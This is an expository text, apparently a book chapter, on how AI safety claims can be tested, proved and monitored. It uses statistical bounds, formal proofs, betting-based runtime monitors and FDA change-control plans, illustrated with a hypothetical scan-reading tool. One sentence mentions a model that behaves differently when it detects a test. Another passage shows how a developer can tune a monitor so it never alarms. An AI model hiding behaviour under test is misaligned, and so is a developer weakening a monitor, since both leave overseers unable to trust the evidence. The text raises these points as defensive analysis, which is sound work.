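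Safety engineers have known about this difficulty for decades. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli projected that finding the last bug that needed to be removed would alone take 340,000 years. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 days.

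Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question from the other side and asked what a period without failures tells an observer who starts with no other knowledge. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand hours and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. To have a 50% chance that it will run for a billion hours without failure, one would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

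Other evidence can help, but only to a limited extent. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, a similar calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A second, separately written program used as a backup reduces failures, but the two programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method available at the time could validate such extreme limits for complex software.

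They did not consider the limits themselves absurd. A failure rate of 10^-9 per hour still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Faster computers change part of the argument. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that developers could simulate very long tests, but added that doubt then moves to the test software and to whatever decides whether each answer is correct. If a simulator records the wrong answer as correct for one image in a million, a run of 4.6 billion images contains about 4,600 such errors, far too many to support a limit of one in a billion. They also rejected the fixed ceilings that others had attributed to them, such as 1 in 10,000, because what a developer can show depends on the system and the evidence. They suggested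 that some systems could start with a less strict limit, openly justified as an acceptable risk. For the emergency brake, that seems more honest than a certificate for 10^-9.

### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including those that no tester would think of and those that an attacker would choose. For a neural network, the developer gives verification software the network's weights, the range of inputs and a property. The software looks for a proof that the property holds throughout that range, or for an input that violates it. For the invented scan reader, the property might be that changing the brightness of any pixels by up to 1% never removes the flag from a particular scan.

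Such a proof would be stronger than RoMA's estimate for the same scan, but it would not establish the developer's central claim. Nobody has a mathematical definition of an urgent finding, so the software cannot check whether the tool's answer on a new scan is correct.

Size is the other obstacle. In many networks, each neuron either passes on a signal or outputs zero, so 300 neurons can have up to 2^300 combinations of "on" and "off". Software can rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with network size. Researchers have proved exact safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 300 neurons each. Levy and Perl (2026) put the practical limit for exact proofs at a few thousand neurons, and the software also needs full access to the network.

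That figure is only a rough guide, because the difficulty depends on the question. Calculating the exact share of unsafe inputs for the same ACAS Xu networks took more than 24 hours, so a failure probability can be harder to establish than a yes-or-no answer. Other tools save time by calculating upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs, and can handle larger networks when the property is narrow. Large language models, with billions of parameters, are still far too large to verify exactly.

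For systems that change over time, engineers can use a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. The function must be zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. Wherever it equals zero, the system's motion must make it decrease. The system can then never reach an unsafe state, however long it runs.

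*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four variables. The system starts within a distance of 0.3 from a central point and must never be more than 2.5 away. The certificate is the sum of the squares of the four variables minus 4, which is zero at a distance of 2. At that distance the controller always pushes the system back towards the centre, so it never gets as far as 2.5. A few lines of algebra prove this for all time, which simulation could not do.

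Finding a suitable function is the hard part, and language models can help. Taheri and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 propose certificates for 100 systems with one to eight variables, and separate software checked each proposal. The model solved 41 with a single prompt, and 90 when it could look up similar problems and revise its proposals after failed checks. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a language model for the task and found certificates several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical methods. The developer does not have to trust the language model, because a sound checker rejects every wrong proposal. But no algorithm can settle every case, and a failed search does not mean that the system is unsafe.

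### Guaranteed safe AI and what every proof assumes

A more ambitious programme would extend proofs from a network's outputs to their effects in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
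- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on probability showing that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

For the hospital, the specification might limit how many patients a year are seriously harmed by a delayed diagnosis. The world model would have to cover how scans arrive, how illnesses progress while patients wait and how quickly doctors open flagged scans. The developer's claim leaves out the last of these. But the proof would rely on an estimate of the doctors' behaviour from data, and its result could be no more reliable than that estimate.

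*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a plan for the British research agency ARIA to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether another AI system stays within agreed limits. Advanced AI would help write a world model and search for proofs, people would audit the model, and a separate program would check each proof. The plan aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. A grid is a sensible place to start because engineers already have good equations for it, which nobody has for conversations with a chatbot.

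Every proof rests on assumptions that it cannot establish. The specification has to describe what people actually want, the real system has to behave like the mathematical one, and the hospital has to run the same network that the developer verified. Littlewood and Strigini considered the gap between the description and the real product more fundamental than mistakes in proofs, which better tools can reduce. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor will struggle to judge how much confidence in a product a proof should add. A dossier should therefore list a proof's assumptions as separate claims, each with its own evidence.

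### Whether tests can predict behaviour without a causal theory

Some researchers doubt that testing can support any safety claim about deep learning. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that safety tests work in other industries because a causal theory links the test to later use. Newton's second law explains why a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Drug trials rely on knowledge of how body weight affects a dose. Deep learning models learn whatever patterns are useful during training, and nobody can say which ones they use.

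Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it on a list in which every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe request does. The toy could pass by reacting to that word alone, then give bomb-making instructions to a child whose request doesn't include it. They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave later. They would require human oversight for high-risk uses and clear warnings about possible failures for other uses.

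The history of bridge building gives the argument some support. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The best reply is that a limited claim needs a representative sample but no causal theory. An opinion poll can estimate how people will vote tomorrow without explaining why, and regulators have approved drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood. The toy's test was misleading because somebody wrote the list of requests instead of drawing it from real use. If 1 in 100 of children's actual requests is dangerous and does not contain "help", a random sample of 299 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one such request, whatever pattern the toy relies on.

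Perl co-wrote both *Beyond Benchmarks* and the certification scheme, and the scheme partly answers *Beyond Benchmarks*. It replaces a general benchmark with a random sample from a stated domain and limits the claim to that domain. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can still miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system. Sampling also offers little protection against an attacker who searches for such a weakness, or against a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

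Stanovsky and colleagues are right about extrapolation, but they go too far in dismissing benchmarks of any size. Newton's law lets engineers use one crash test to predict results at many untested speeds, whereas a random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. After 2,995 random scans without a miss, the scan reader's developer can defend its limit of 1 in 1,000 for similar patients on the same scanners. It would need a new sample to defend that limit for a children's hospital.

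## Keeping the evidence valid while the system runs

Once the hypothetical scan reader is in use, the specialists' daily checks give the developer new evidence every evening. The fixed-sample tests used before release are no longer valid, because they assume the developer looks at the results only once.

### Why a test repeated every day loses its guarantee

Suppose the developer raises the alarm whenever specialists find two or more misses in one day's 100 scans. If the tool misses exactly 1 scan in 1,000, this happens on fewer than 1 day in 200, but over a year of daily checks the chance of at least one false alarm is about 82%.

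Pooling all the results so far slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated up to 1,000 results from a process with a known average and calculated an ordinary 90% lower bound on that average. The bound was wrong in no more than 10% of runs when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they kept recalculating it, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

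*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look favorable back to the 1940s. Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. In an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. A safety developer would be similarly tempted to recalculate its upper bound every evening and stop on the first day it drops below the limit.

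One fix is to divide the permitted 5% error among all the planned looks at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this makes the test much less sensitive, because it doesn't account for each look reusing most of the same data.

### Betting against the claim

A better repair is to have a sceptic bet against the claim, starting with $1, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The sceptic cannot borrow, so the money never falls below zero. If the $1 still grows into a large sum, the claim is probably false.

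Mathematicians call the sceptic's money over time a test martingale. It starts at 1, is never negative and, if the claim is true, has an expected next value equal to its current value:

E[Mₜ | results so far] = Mₜ₋₁

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a process can grow large by luck:

P(Mₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, a sceptic who bets against a true claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. This bound holds however long the betting continues, so the developer can check the results as often as it likes.

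Suppose the scan reader's developer wants to detect a rise in the miss rate from the claimed 0.001 to 0.005. Ramdas and colleagues explain that the fastest-growing bet is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of each result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the claimed rate. A miss multiplies the score by 0.005/0.001 = 5, and a correct scan multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. These odds are fair at the claimed rate because the average multiplier is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × (0.995/0.999) = 1. If the tool's miss rate is below the claimed rate, the sceptic loses money on average, so the guarantee still holds.

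The developer raises the alarm when the score reaches 20. Two misses among the first 50 scans would be enough. If the miss rate has risen to 0.005, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.005 × ln 5 + 0.995 × ln 0.996 ≈ 0.00406

per scan. Dividing ln 20 by this figure gives about 740 checked scans, a little over a week at 100 a day. The true average is closer to 890 scans, or nine days, because the alarm always comes on a miss, which usually carries the score well past 20. For the same reason, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% instead of 5%.

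This bet works badly for smaller rises. If the miss rate settles at 0.002, twice the limit, the score shrinks on average and the alarm probably never comes. The score breaks even at a miss rate of about 0.0025. The developer can fix this by splitting the initial dollar, betting half on a rise to 0.002 and half on a rise to 0.005. That delays detection of the larger rise by less than two days. Detecting the smaller one still takes about 100 days, during which the tool misses about 200 more findings than the limit allows.

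The same idea produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals Cₜ that all contain the true value θ with a stated probability:

P(θ is in Cₜ for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

An ordinary confidence interval gives this guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. The developer builds a 95% confidence sequence for the miss rate by running a separate bet against every possible rate and keeping the rates for which the sceptic's money has not yet reached $20.

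The developer can also bet in the other direction, to support its claim without fixing the number of checks in advance. It bets against the statement "the miss rate is at least 0.001" by multiplying the score by about 1.0008 for each correct scan and by 0.2 for each miss. The tool passes when the score reaches 20, which takes about 3,740 scans without a miss, and each miss adds about 2,010 more. The fixed test needed only 2,995 scans, but a single miss ended it. With the bet, the developer can check every evening, continue after a miss and stop as soon as the tool passes. A tool whose miss rate is 0.001 or higher still has at most a 5% chance of ever passing.

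### Why a long good period delays the alarm

While the tool runs exactly at its limit, the alarm score typically shrinks by a factor of about 11 every 1,000 scans. After 100 such days, it is about 4 in 100 billion. If the miss rate then jumps to 0.005, the score takes about 5,900 scans to get back to 1. The alarm comes 68 days after the jump instead of nine, and in those 59 extra days the tool misses about 470 more findings than the limit allows.

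Restarted detectors avoid this. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalize two classic designs, in which Lₙ is the factor for the latest scan (here 5 or 0.996) and the score starts at 0:

- CUSUM: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)
- Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM resets the sceptic's money to $1 whenever it falls below that. Shiryaev–Roberts gives the sceptic a new dollar to bet before every scan and adds up the money from all the bets. In a long run without misses, the Shiryaev–Roberts score settles at about 249 instead of shrinking towards zero.

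The guarantee is now weaker. Because new money keeps coming in, Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and one is practically certain eventually. Shin and colleagues prove that a threshold of b gives an average of at least b scans before a false alarm. With a threshold of 20, the guaranteed average would be only 20 scans, a fraction of one day's checks. To guarantee no more than one false alarm a year on average, the developer needs a threshold of 36,500, the number of scans that specialists check in a year. Detecting a rise to 0.005 with Shiryaev–Roberts then takes about 12 days on average, however long the good period was.

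A detector can average about a year before its first false alarm and still give half of all hospitals one in the first week, if the other half have none for two years. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, rules this out for detectors of this kind by proving that the chance of a false alarm within the first t scans is at most t/b. For the invented hospital, the chance in the first 30 days is therefore at most 3,000/36,500, or about 8%.

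A middle option is to keep the total stakes of all the restarted bets to $1 or less, which preserves the lifetime limit of 5%. Shin and colleagues note that the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the good period, so going from 100 good days to 1,000 adds about as much delay as going from 10 to 100. For a tool that will run for years, with somebody available to investigate, one false alarm a year seems the better choice.

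### Harmful changes and harmless ones

A monitor that reacts to every change will waste the specialists' time, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test only for changes that raise the error rate by more than a preset tolerance. Their method calculates an upper bound on the error rate before release and a lower confidence sequence for the error rate in use. It raises the alarm when the lower bound in use exceeds the upper bound from before release by more than the tolerance.

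The method was tested on image classifiers trained on clean pictures and then fed distorted ones. On handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 50 repetitions per setting, the clean pictures caused no deterioration. Shifting the digit within the picture was the only distortion that was consistently harmful. It looks like the mildest one to a person, so someone judging by the inputs would probably have guessed wrong. On colour photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog consistently did more damage than the tolerance of five points. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detection falls as the increase in error gets larger.

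When inputs keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since launch. That average responds slowly to a rise in errors after a good start, so a restarted detector suits the hospital better. If the scan reader's miss rate is 0.001 for 100 days and then jumps to 0.005, the average takes another 34 days to pass 0.002, and allowing for chance would add to the delay.

### Monitoring without labels

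The specialists' answers, or labels, cover only 100 of the day's 2,000 scans. A developer that watches the inputs alone can use all 2,000. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard tool for this, the conformal test martingale. Applied to scans, it works as follows:

1. Give each scan a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the typical scans at release.
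2. Calculate the share p of all scans so far, including the new one, that are at least as unusual, and break ties at random.
3. If the scans still come from the same source, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
4. Bet against that by multiplying a running score by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). With ε = −1, the sceptic bets on unusual scans, so p = 0.05 multiplies the score by 1.45 and p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

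Ville's inequality applies again. The score can become very large when the change is large. In an experiment on wine-quality data, *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) reports scores of about 10⁷⁰, with the sharp rise starting soon after the change. The paper suggests retraining a model once such a score passes a threshold.

Monitoring a system's inputs is not enough to show whether it is still safe. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated tool that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the inputs change but the predictions remain good. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, the predictions may fail. If a new microbe appears that is especially severe in children, the predictions fail even though the mix of ages stays the same, so a monitor that tracks only age cannot detect the problem. Their method, WATCH, therefore runs an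 input monitor alongside one that also uses outcomes. If only the second raises an alarm, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has likely changed.

An input alarm on the scan reader is a good reason to have specialists check more scans of the new kind, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence for the claim about misses.

A monitor can combine a few true labels with many unlabelled inputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the unlabelled inputs provisionally, and uses the true labels to correct that model's average error. Each step of the tests had one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. In an image test, the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only true labels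 raised it at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised it. In a test on a language model that answers questions, the combined monitor cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220.

These gains are useful but modest, and the monitors had a false-alarm allowance of 25%, five times the scan reader's. The 1,900 unchecked scans also add almost nothing if the second model misses the same findings as the scan reader.

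### Monitoring a learned barrier certificate

A betting score can also test the assumptions of a proof, such as a barrier certificate, while a system runs. For a system with some randomness, the certificate limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state but does not rule it out. It uses a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average as the system moves. The chance of staying safe is then at least 1 minus the starting value of B, so if B starts at 0.02, the chance is at least 98%. When a developer learns B from data, B may still rise on average in states that nobody tested, or may start to do so when the surroundings change.

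Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test that condition by betting against it. After each step, their monitor multiplies a score by 1 + λ × (the change in B). It sets the stake λ using only earlier steps, raises it when B has recently been rising, and keeps it small enough that the score cannot go negative. They ran 1,000 simulated trials of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with a 5% false-alarm limit. When the certificates were valid, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. For two invalid certificates, it exceeded 5% from about four in five starting states.

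The next test used a robot arm controlled by a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. The faults introduced included rotating the arm's commands and pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a permitted workspace. Of 180 faulty runs, 83 (46.11%) were unsafe without intervention, compared with 19 (10.56%) when an alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs and took less than half a millisecond per step.

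The result depended heavily on the threshold. The 10.56% came from a threshold that started low, which raised the permitted chance of a false alarm from 10% to about 27%. The share of faulty runs that were unsafe rose to 22.22% with a constant threshold and 36.11% with one that started high. Some failures were also too quick for the method to catch, because the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

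Stopping the arm did not repair it: it completed its task in 5.56% of faulty runs with the stop and 6.67% without. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the arm's movements, its completion rate rose to 56.11%, and it was unsafe in 0.56% of runs. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger had used a similar loop for systems without randomness in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024). They retrain both the controller and the certificate on the runs that a monitor flags, and repeat this until the monitor finds no more violations. One of their monitors also estimates the time left before a violation, which could help with fast failures.

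An alarm of this kind is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of harm. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated systems, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe. The score restarts with every run, so a robot with a 10% false-alarm limit that does 100 runs a day could raise ten false alarms a day. The developer can divide a single limit among all the runs, but this makes the monitor less sensitive in each run.

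### What an alarm must cause

A hospital could collect all these measurements on a screen without anyone knowing which part of the dossier they affect. A safety performance indicator avoids this by tying a measurement and its threshold to one claim, so that crossing the threshold puts that claim in doubt. Cârlan's tool for self-driving vehicles works on this principle. For the invented scan reader, the four claims in the dossier could have these indicators:

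| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Misses stayed within the limit | Shiryaev–Roberts score from the specialists' checks | 36,500 | Withdraw the claim; a doctor looks through unflagged scans the same day |
| 1.2 Future scans resemble the checked ones | Scans a day from the new scanner type | More than 60 | Use the tool only on the older scanners until specialists have checked enough new scans |
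| 1.3 The hospital runs the checked version | Fingerprint of the installed file | Any mismatch | Stop the tool and reinstall the checked version |
| 1.4 The tool reads every scan | Scans still unread after an hour | More than 10 | Doctors sort the scans by hand; urgent ones left unread count as misses |

One indicator can have several thresholds. A threshold of 3,000 on the Shiryaev–Roberts score, which gives at most one false alarm a month on average, might trigger an investigation. A threshold of 36,500 would trigger withdrawal of the claim, and one of 365,000, which gives at most one false alarm in ten years on average, might trigger a shutdown of the tool. Each tenfold increase in the threshold delays detection by nearly six days.

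Withdrawing a claim and shutting down the tool should be separate decisions. At a miss rate of 0.005, the tool overlooks 10 of the day's 40 urgent scans but still flags the other 30. If the hospital switches it off without a replacement, all 40 wait their turn. Keeping the tool running while a doctor quickly checks the unflagged scans may be safer. The claim must still be withdrawn at once, because nobody should rely on a limit that the evidence contradicts. The developer and the hospital should agree on the fallback before release and record who can order each step.

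### How monitoring fails

Labels can arrive late. If specialists take two weeks to report, every detection comes two weeks later, which at a miss rate of 0.005 means about 112 more misses than the limit allows. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method keeps its guarantee when batches are delayed, but it doesn't shorten the delay. If difficult scans take longest to label, the delay also biases the score, because it then reflects mostly easy scans. The developer should enter results in the order in which the hospital selected the scans, and treat a growing backlog as grounds for an alarm.

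Wrong labels are worse because they can keep the alarm from going off at all. If the specialists overlook half of the findings that the tool misses, a rise to 0.005 looks like a rise to 0.0025, which is almost exactly the break-even point of the original bet. The score then hardly grows, however many scans the specialists check. This is another reason to resolve defeater D-3, the doubt about findings that both the tool and the specialists overlook.

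Some harms are so rare that they rarely appear in the daily sample. If the tool fails dangerously on 1 scan in 100,000, the hospital has such a failure about every 50 days, but the sample contains one only about every 1,000 days. The developer has to search for these cases separately, for example by sending specialists every scan that resembles a known failure, and keep the results out of the random sample so they don't distort the estimated miss rate.

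Incident reports can catch rare failures, but their number depends on how willing people are to report. A tool at its limit misses about 60 findings a month. If doctors report one in ten, the developer receives six reports. If the tool then misses five times as many findings and busy doctors report only one in 50, the developer still receives six. The developer can use the random sample to check the reporting rate, by counting how many of the misses that specialists found were also reported.

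Finally, a developer can make its monitor less likely to raise an alarm without breaking any statistical rule. Suppose the developer bets on a rise in the miss rate to 0.02 instead of 0.005. The false-alarm limit is still 5%, but the score now shrinks on average even when the tool misses five times as many findings as the miss-rate limit allows. The developer could truthfully report a valid monitor and no alarms. A dossier should therefore state, next to the false-alarm limit, the smallest rise that the monitor can reliably detect and the average number of days it takes to detect it.

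## Approving a changed model without starting again

An alarm from the monitor often leads the developer to retrain the model, and the specialists' checks of the old model are not direct evidence about the new one. The developer of the hypothetical scan reader can test the new version from scratch, compare it with the old one, or follow a procedure that a regulator approved before the change.

Testing from scratch gives the clearest answer but takes specialists 30 days, so a developer that retrained every month would replace each version at about the time it passed.

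A comparison lets the developer reuse what it knows about the old version. The dossier's evidence entry for version 2.3 gives an upper bound of 0.00079 misses per scan. If the developer shows that the new version adds fewer than 0.0002 misses per scan, the new version's miss rate is below 0.00099, just inside the limit. If each of these two bounds holds at 95% confidence, the conclusion holds at 90%.

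### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

American regulators traditionally evaluate a medical device at one point in time and expect it to stay largely the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes after sale generally require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which they submit together with the device. Once the FDA has authorized both, the manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission.

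The current guidance on these plans is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. A plan has three parts, shown here with invented entries for the scan reader:

| Part | What it covers | Entry for the scan reader |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it may happen, whether software makes it automatically and whether all customers get it | Retrain at most twice a year on scans from the new scanner type, to lower the failure limit for those scans from 0.01 to 0.003 |
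| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | No miss in 997 random scans from the new scanners; fewer than 0.0002 extra misses per scan on all other scans |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, separately and combined | The tool may get worse at reading portable scans while it improves on the new scanners |

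The new scanners produce 40 scans a day, so specialists would need 25 days to check 997 of them. If the retrained version passed, the hospital could use the new scanners for 10% of its scans and still have a total of 0.00095. With the old version, the same share raised the total to 0.00165.

Brown and Szewczyk's legal summary of the August text, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), stresses that the manufacturer must carry out each change exactly as the plan prescribes. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. Under the previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), if a new version fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, so it can't keep retesting until the version passes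 by chance.

One of the FDA's hypothetical cases closely resembles the scan reader. The software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes and to use the software with additional X-ray machines. The manufacturer then trains a model on the same images to detect a collapsed lung, and the new model performs just as well as the feeding-tube model. Adding collapsed-lung detection still needs a new submission because the plan doesn't mention it.

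Under its plan, the manufacturer of a skin-lesion tool can extend it to more smartphones if their cameras meet the stated specifications, but it needs a new submission to extend the tool to heat-sensing cameras or offer it directly to patients. Even a change listed in the plan needs a new submission if the manufacturer can't follow the plan's protocol. In one example, the plan covers retraining a tool that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to use a different standard for the correct answers than the one in the protocol. Almost any change to the plan itself also needs a new submission.

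*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original device. The manufacturer also had to show that it was not unacceptably worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients, and to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

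Few devices have such a plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. The figure is low partly because the FDA did not finalize its guidance until December 2024. Some manufacturers may also not intend to retrain their models.

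The exact number of plans is uncertain. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 among devices authorized in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 among radiology devices cleared in 2025. The total of 50 is more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. The counts probably differ because the FDA's database and a device's public summary can disagree, as they did for 9 of the 34 devices in the radiology study. None of the public summaries in that study described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would lead to retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot see them.

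### Labelling only the disagreements

A plan still needs a test that can tell whether the new version is worse. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proposes one called DISCERN. When two versions give the same answer for a scan, both are right or both are wrong, so that scan cannot make one version's error rate higher than the other's. The difference between the error rates therefore cannot exceed the disagreement rate ρ, the share of inputs on which the two versions give different outputs:

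|error rate of new version − error rate of old version| ≤ ρ

The developer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase in the error rate that it will accept, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run both versions on live inputs. Users see only the old version's answers.
2. Count the disagreements and keep an upper bound on ρ, using a confidence sequence so that the bound stays valid however often the developer looks.
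3. If the upper bound falls below ε, approve the update. No specialist has labelled anything.
4. Otherwise, pick some of the disagreements at random for specialists to label. Score each one +1 if only the new version is wrong, −1 if only the old version is wrong and 0 if both are. Divide the score by the chance of picking that input, so that one picked with a probability of 1 in 4 counts four times. Every agreement scores 0.
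5. Average the scores over all inputs and calculate a confidence sequence for the difference in error rates. Approve the update if the upper end falls below ε, and reject it if the lower end rises above 0.

The developer may use another model to identify suspicious disagreements and give them a higher chance of selection. A poor model wastes labels but does not invalidate the result. However, the decision to label an input must not depend on the outcome of the case. If the hospital sent specialists the scans that patients had complained about, the estimate would be biased.

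Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models. Of these, 715 pairs consisted of classifiers for images, text or documents, and 70 consisted of language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort text into categories. Balachandran had the correct answers for every pair and could therefore compare each of DISCERN's verdicts with the true change in error. The trials replayed more than 14,000 streams of inputs.

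At a tolerance of one percentage point, DISCERN completed 56% of the 1,672 audits of harmless updates without any labels. In another 163 audits, the old and new models disagreed too often for this, and DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for an auditor who labels every input. The median reduction per audit was about sevenfold. When an update raised the error rate by at least two percentage points, DISCERN rejected it within 5,000 inputs in 651 of 660 streams. It never rejected an update that was no worse than the old model.

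If a changed model rarely disagrees with its predecessor, the change can have done little harm, but frequent disagreement does not show how much harm it did. After retraining on data with 10% of the labels corrupted, models typically disagreed with their predecessors on 0.5% of inputs, and their error rate rose by only 0.05 points. Halving the rank of a classifier's weights to reduce the computing resources it needs produced 15% disagreement and raised the error rate by 14 points. An engineer might have expected that change to be as safe as storing the weights with fewer digits, which altered hardly any answers.

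The guarantee is weaker when inputs change during the test. With artificial bursts of unusual inputs, the confidence sequence missed the true average difference in 16% of streams, although it is meant to miss in at most 5%. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced the miss rate to 6.5%.

DISCERN's guarantee also excludes open-ended generated text. Two versions of a chatbot word nearly every answer differently, so they disagree almost all the time, mostly in harmless ways. Whether an answer is good also depends on someone's judgment rather than a fixed label. A developer could still use the method on a narrower question, such as whether the chatbot refuses a request, if a fixed rule determines which answers count as refusals. The certificate would then cover only refusals.

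### What a tolerance of one percentage point allows

Suppose the scan reader's developer will accept an error rate up to one percentage point higher. If the old and new versions disagree on 0.5% of scans, the new version can be at most 0.5 points worse. The developer can show this without labels, but needs enough scans to establish the disagreement rate. With 10 disagreements in one day's 2,000 scans, an ordinary 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.85%, which is below the tolerance. A confidence sequence would take somewhat longer to get below it.

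At 5% disagreement, or 100 scans a day, the developer does need labels. If the new version is no worse, a fixed-sample test needs about 3,100 labelled scans for an 80% chance of showing that it is within the tolerance. An auditor who labels only the scans on which the versions disagree needs about 155 labels, one-twentieth as many. In theory, this always reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ρ, but that rule leaves out constant factors, and the savings in the trials were smaller.

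The tolerance is far too loose for this tool, though. One percentage point is 0.01, ten times the scan reader's whole failure limit of 0.001. It would allow almost 20 more missed findings a day, when the hospital has only 40 urgent scans, so a new version that missed nearly half of them could be certified.

The margin of 0.0002 from the earlier comparison is 50 times tighter. To pass without labels, the versions would have to disagree on fewer than 1 scan in 5,000. A small bug fix may meet that limit, but a retrained model often will not. Some of the fine-tuned language models in Balachandran's trials disagreed with their predecessors on up to 31% of inputs. The developer can improve its chances of passing by not counting scans that only the new version flags, since an extra flag cannot cause an extra miss.

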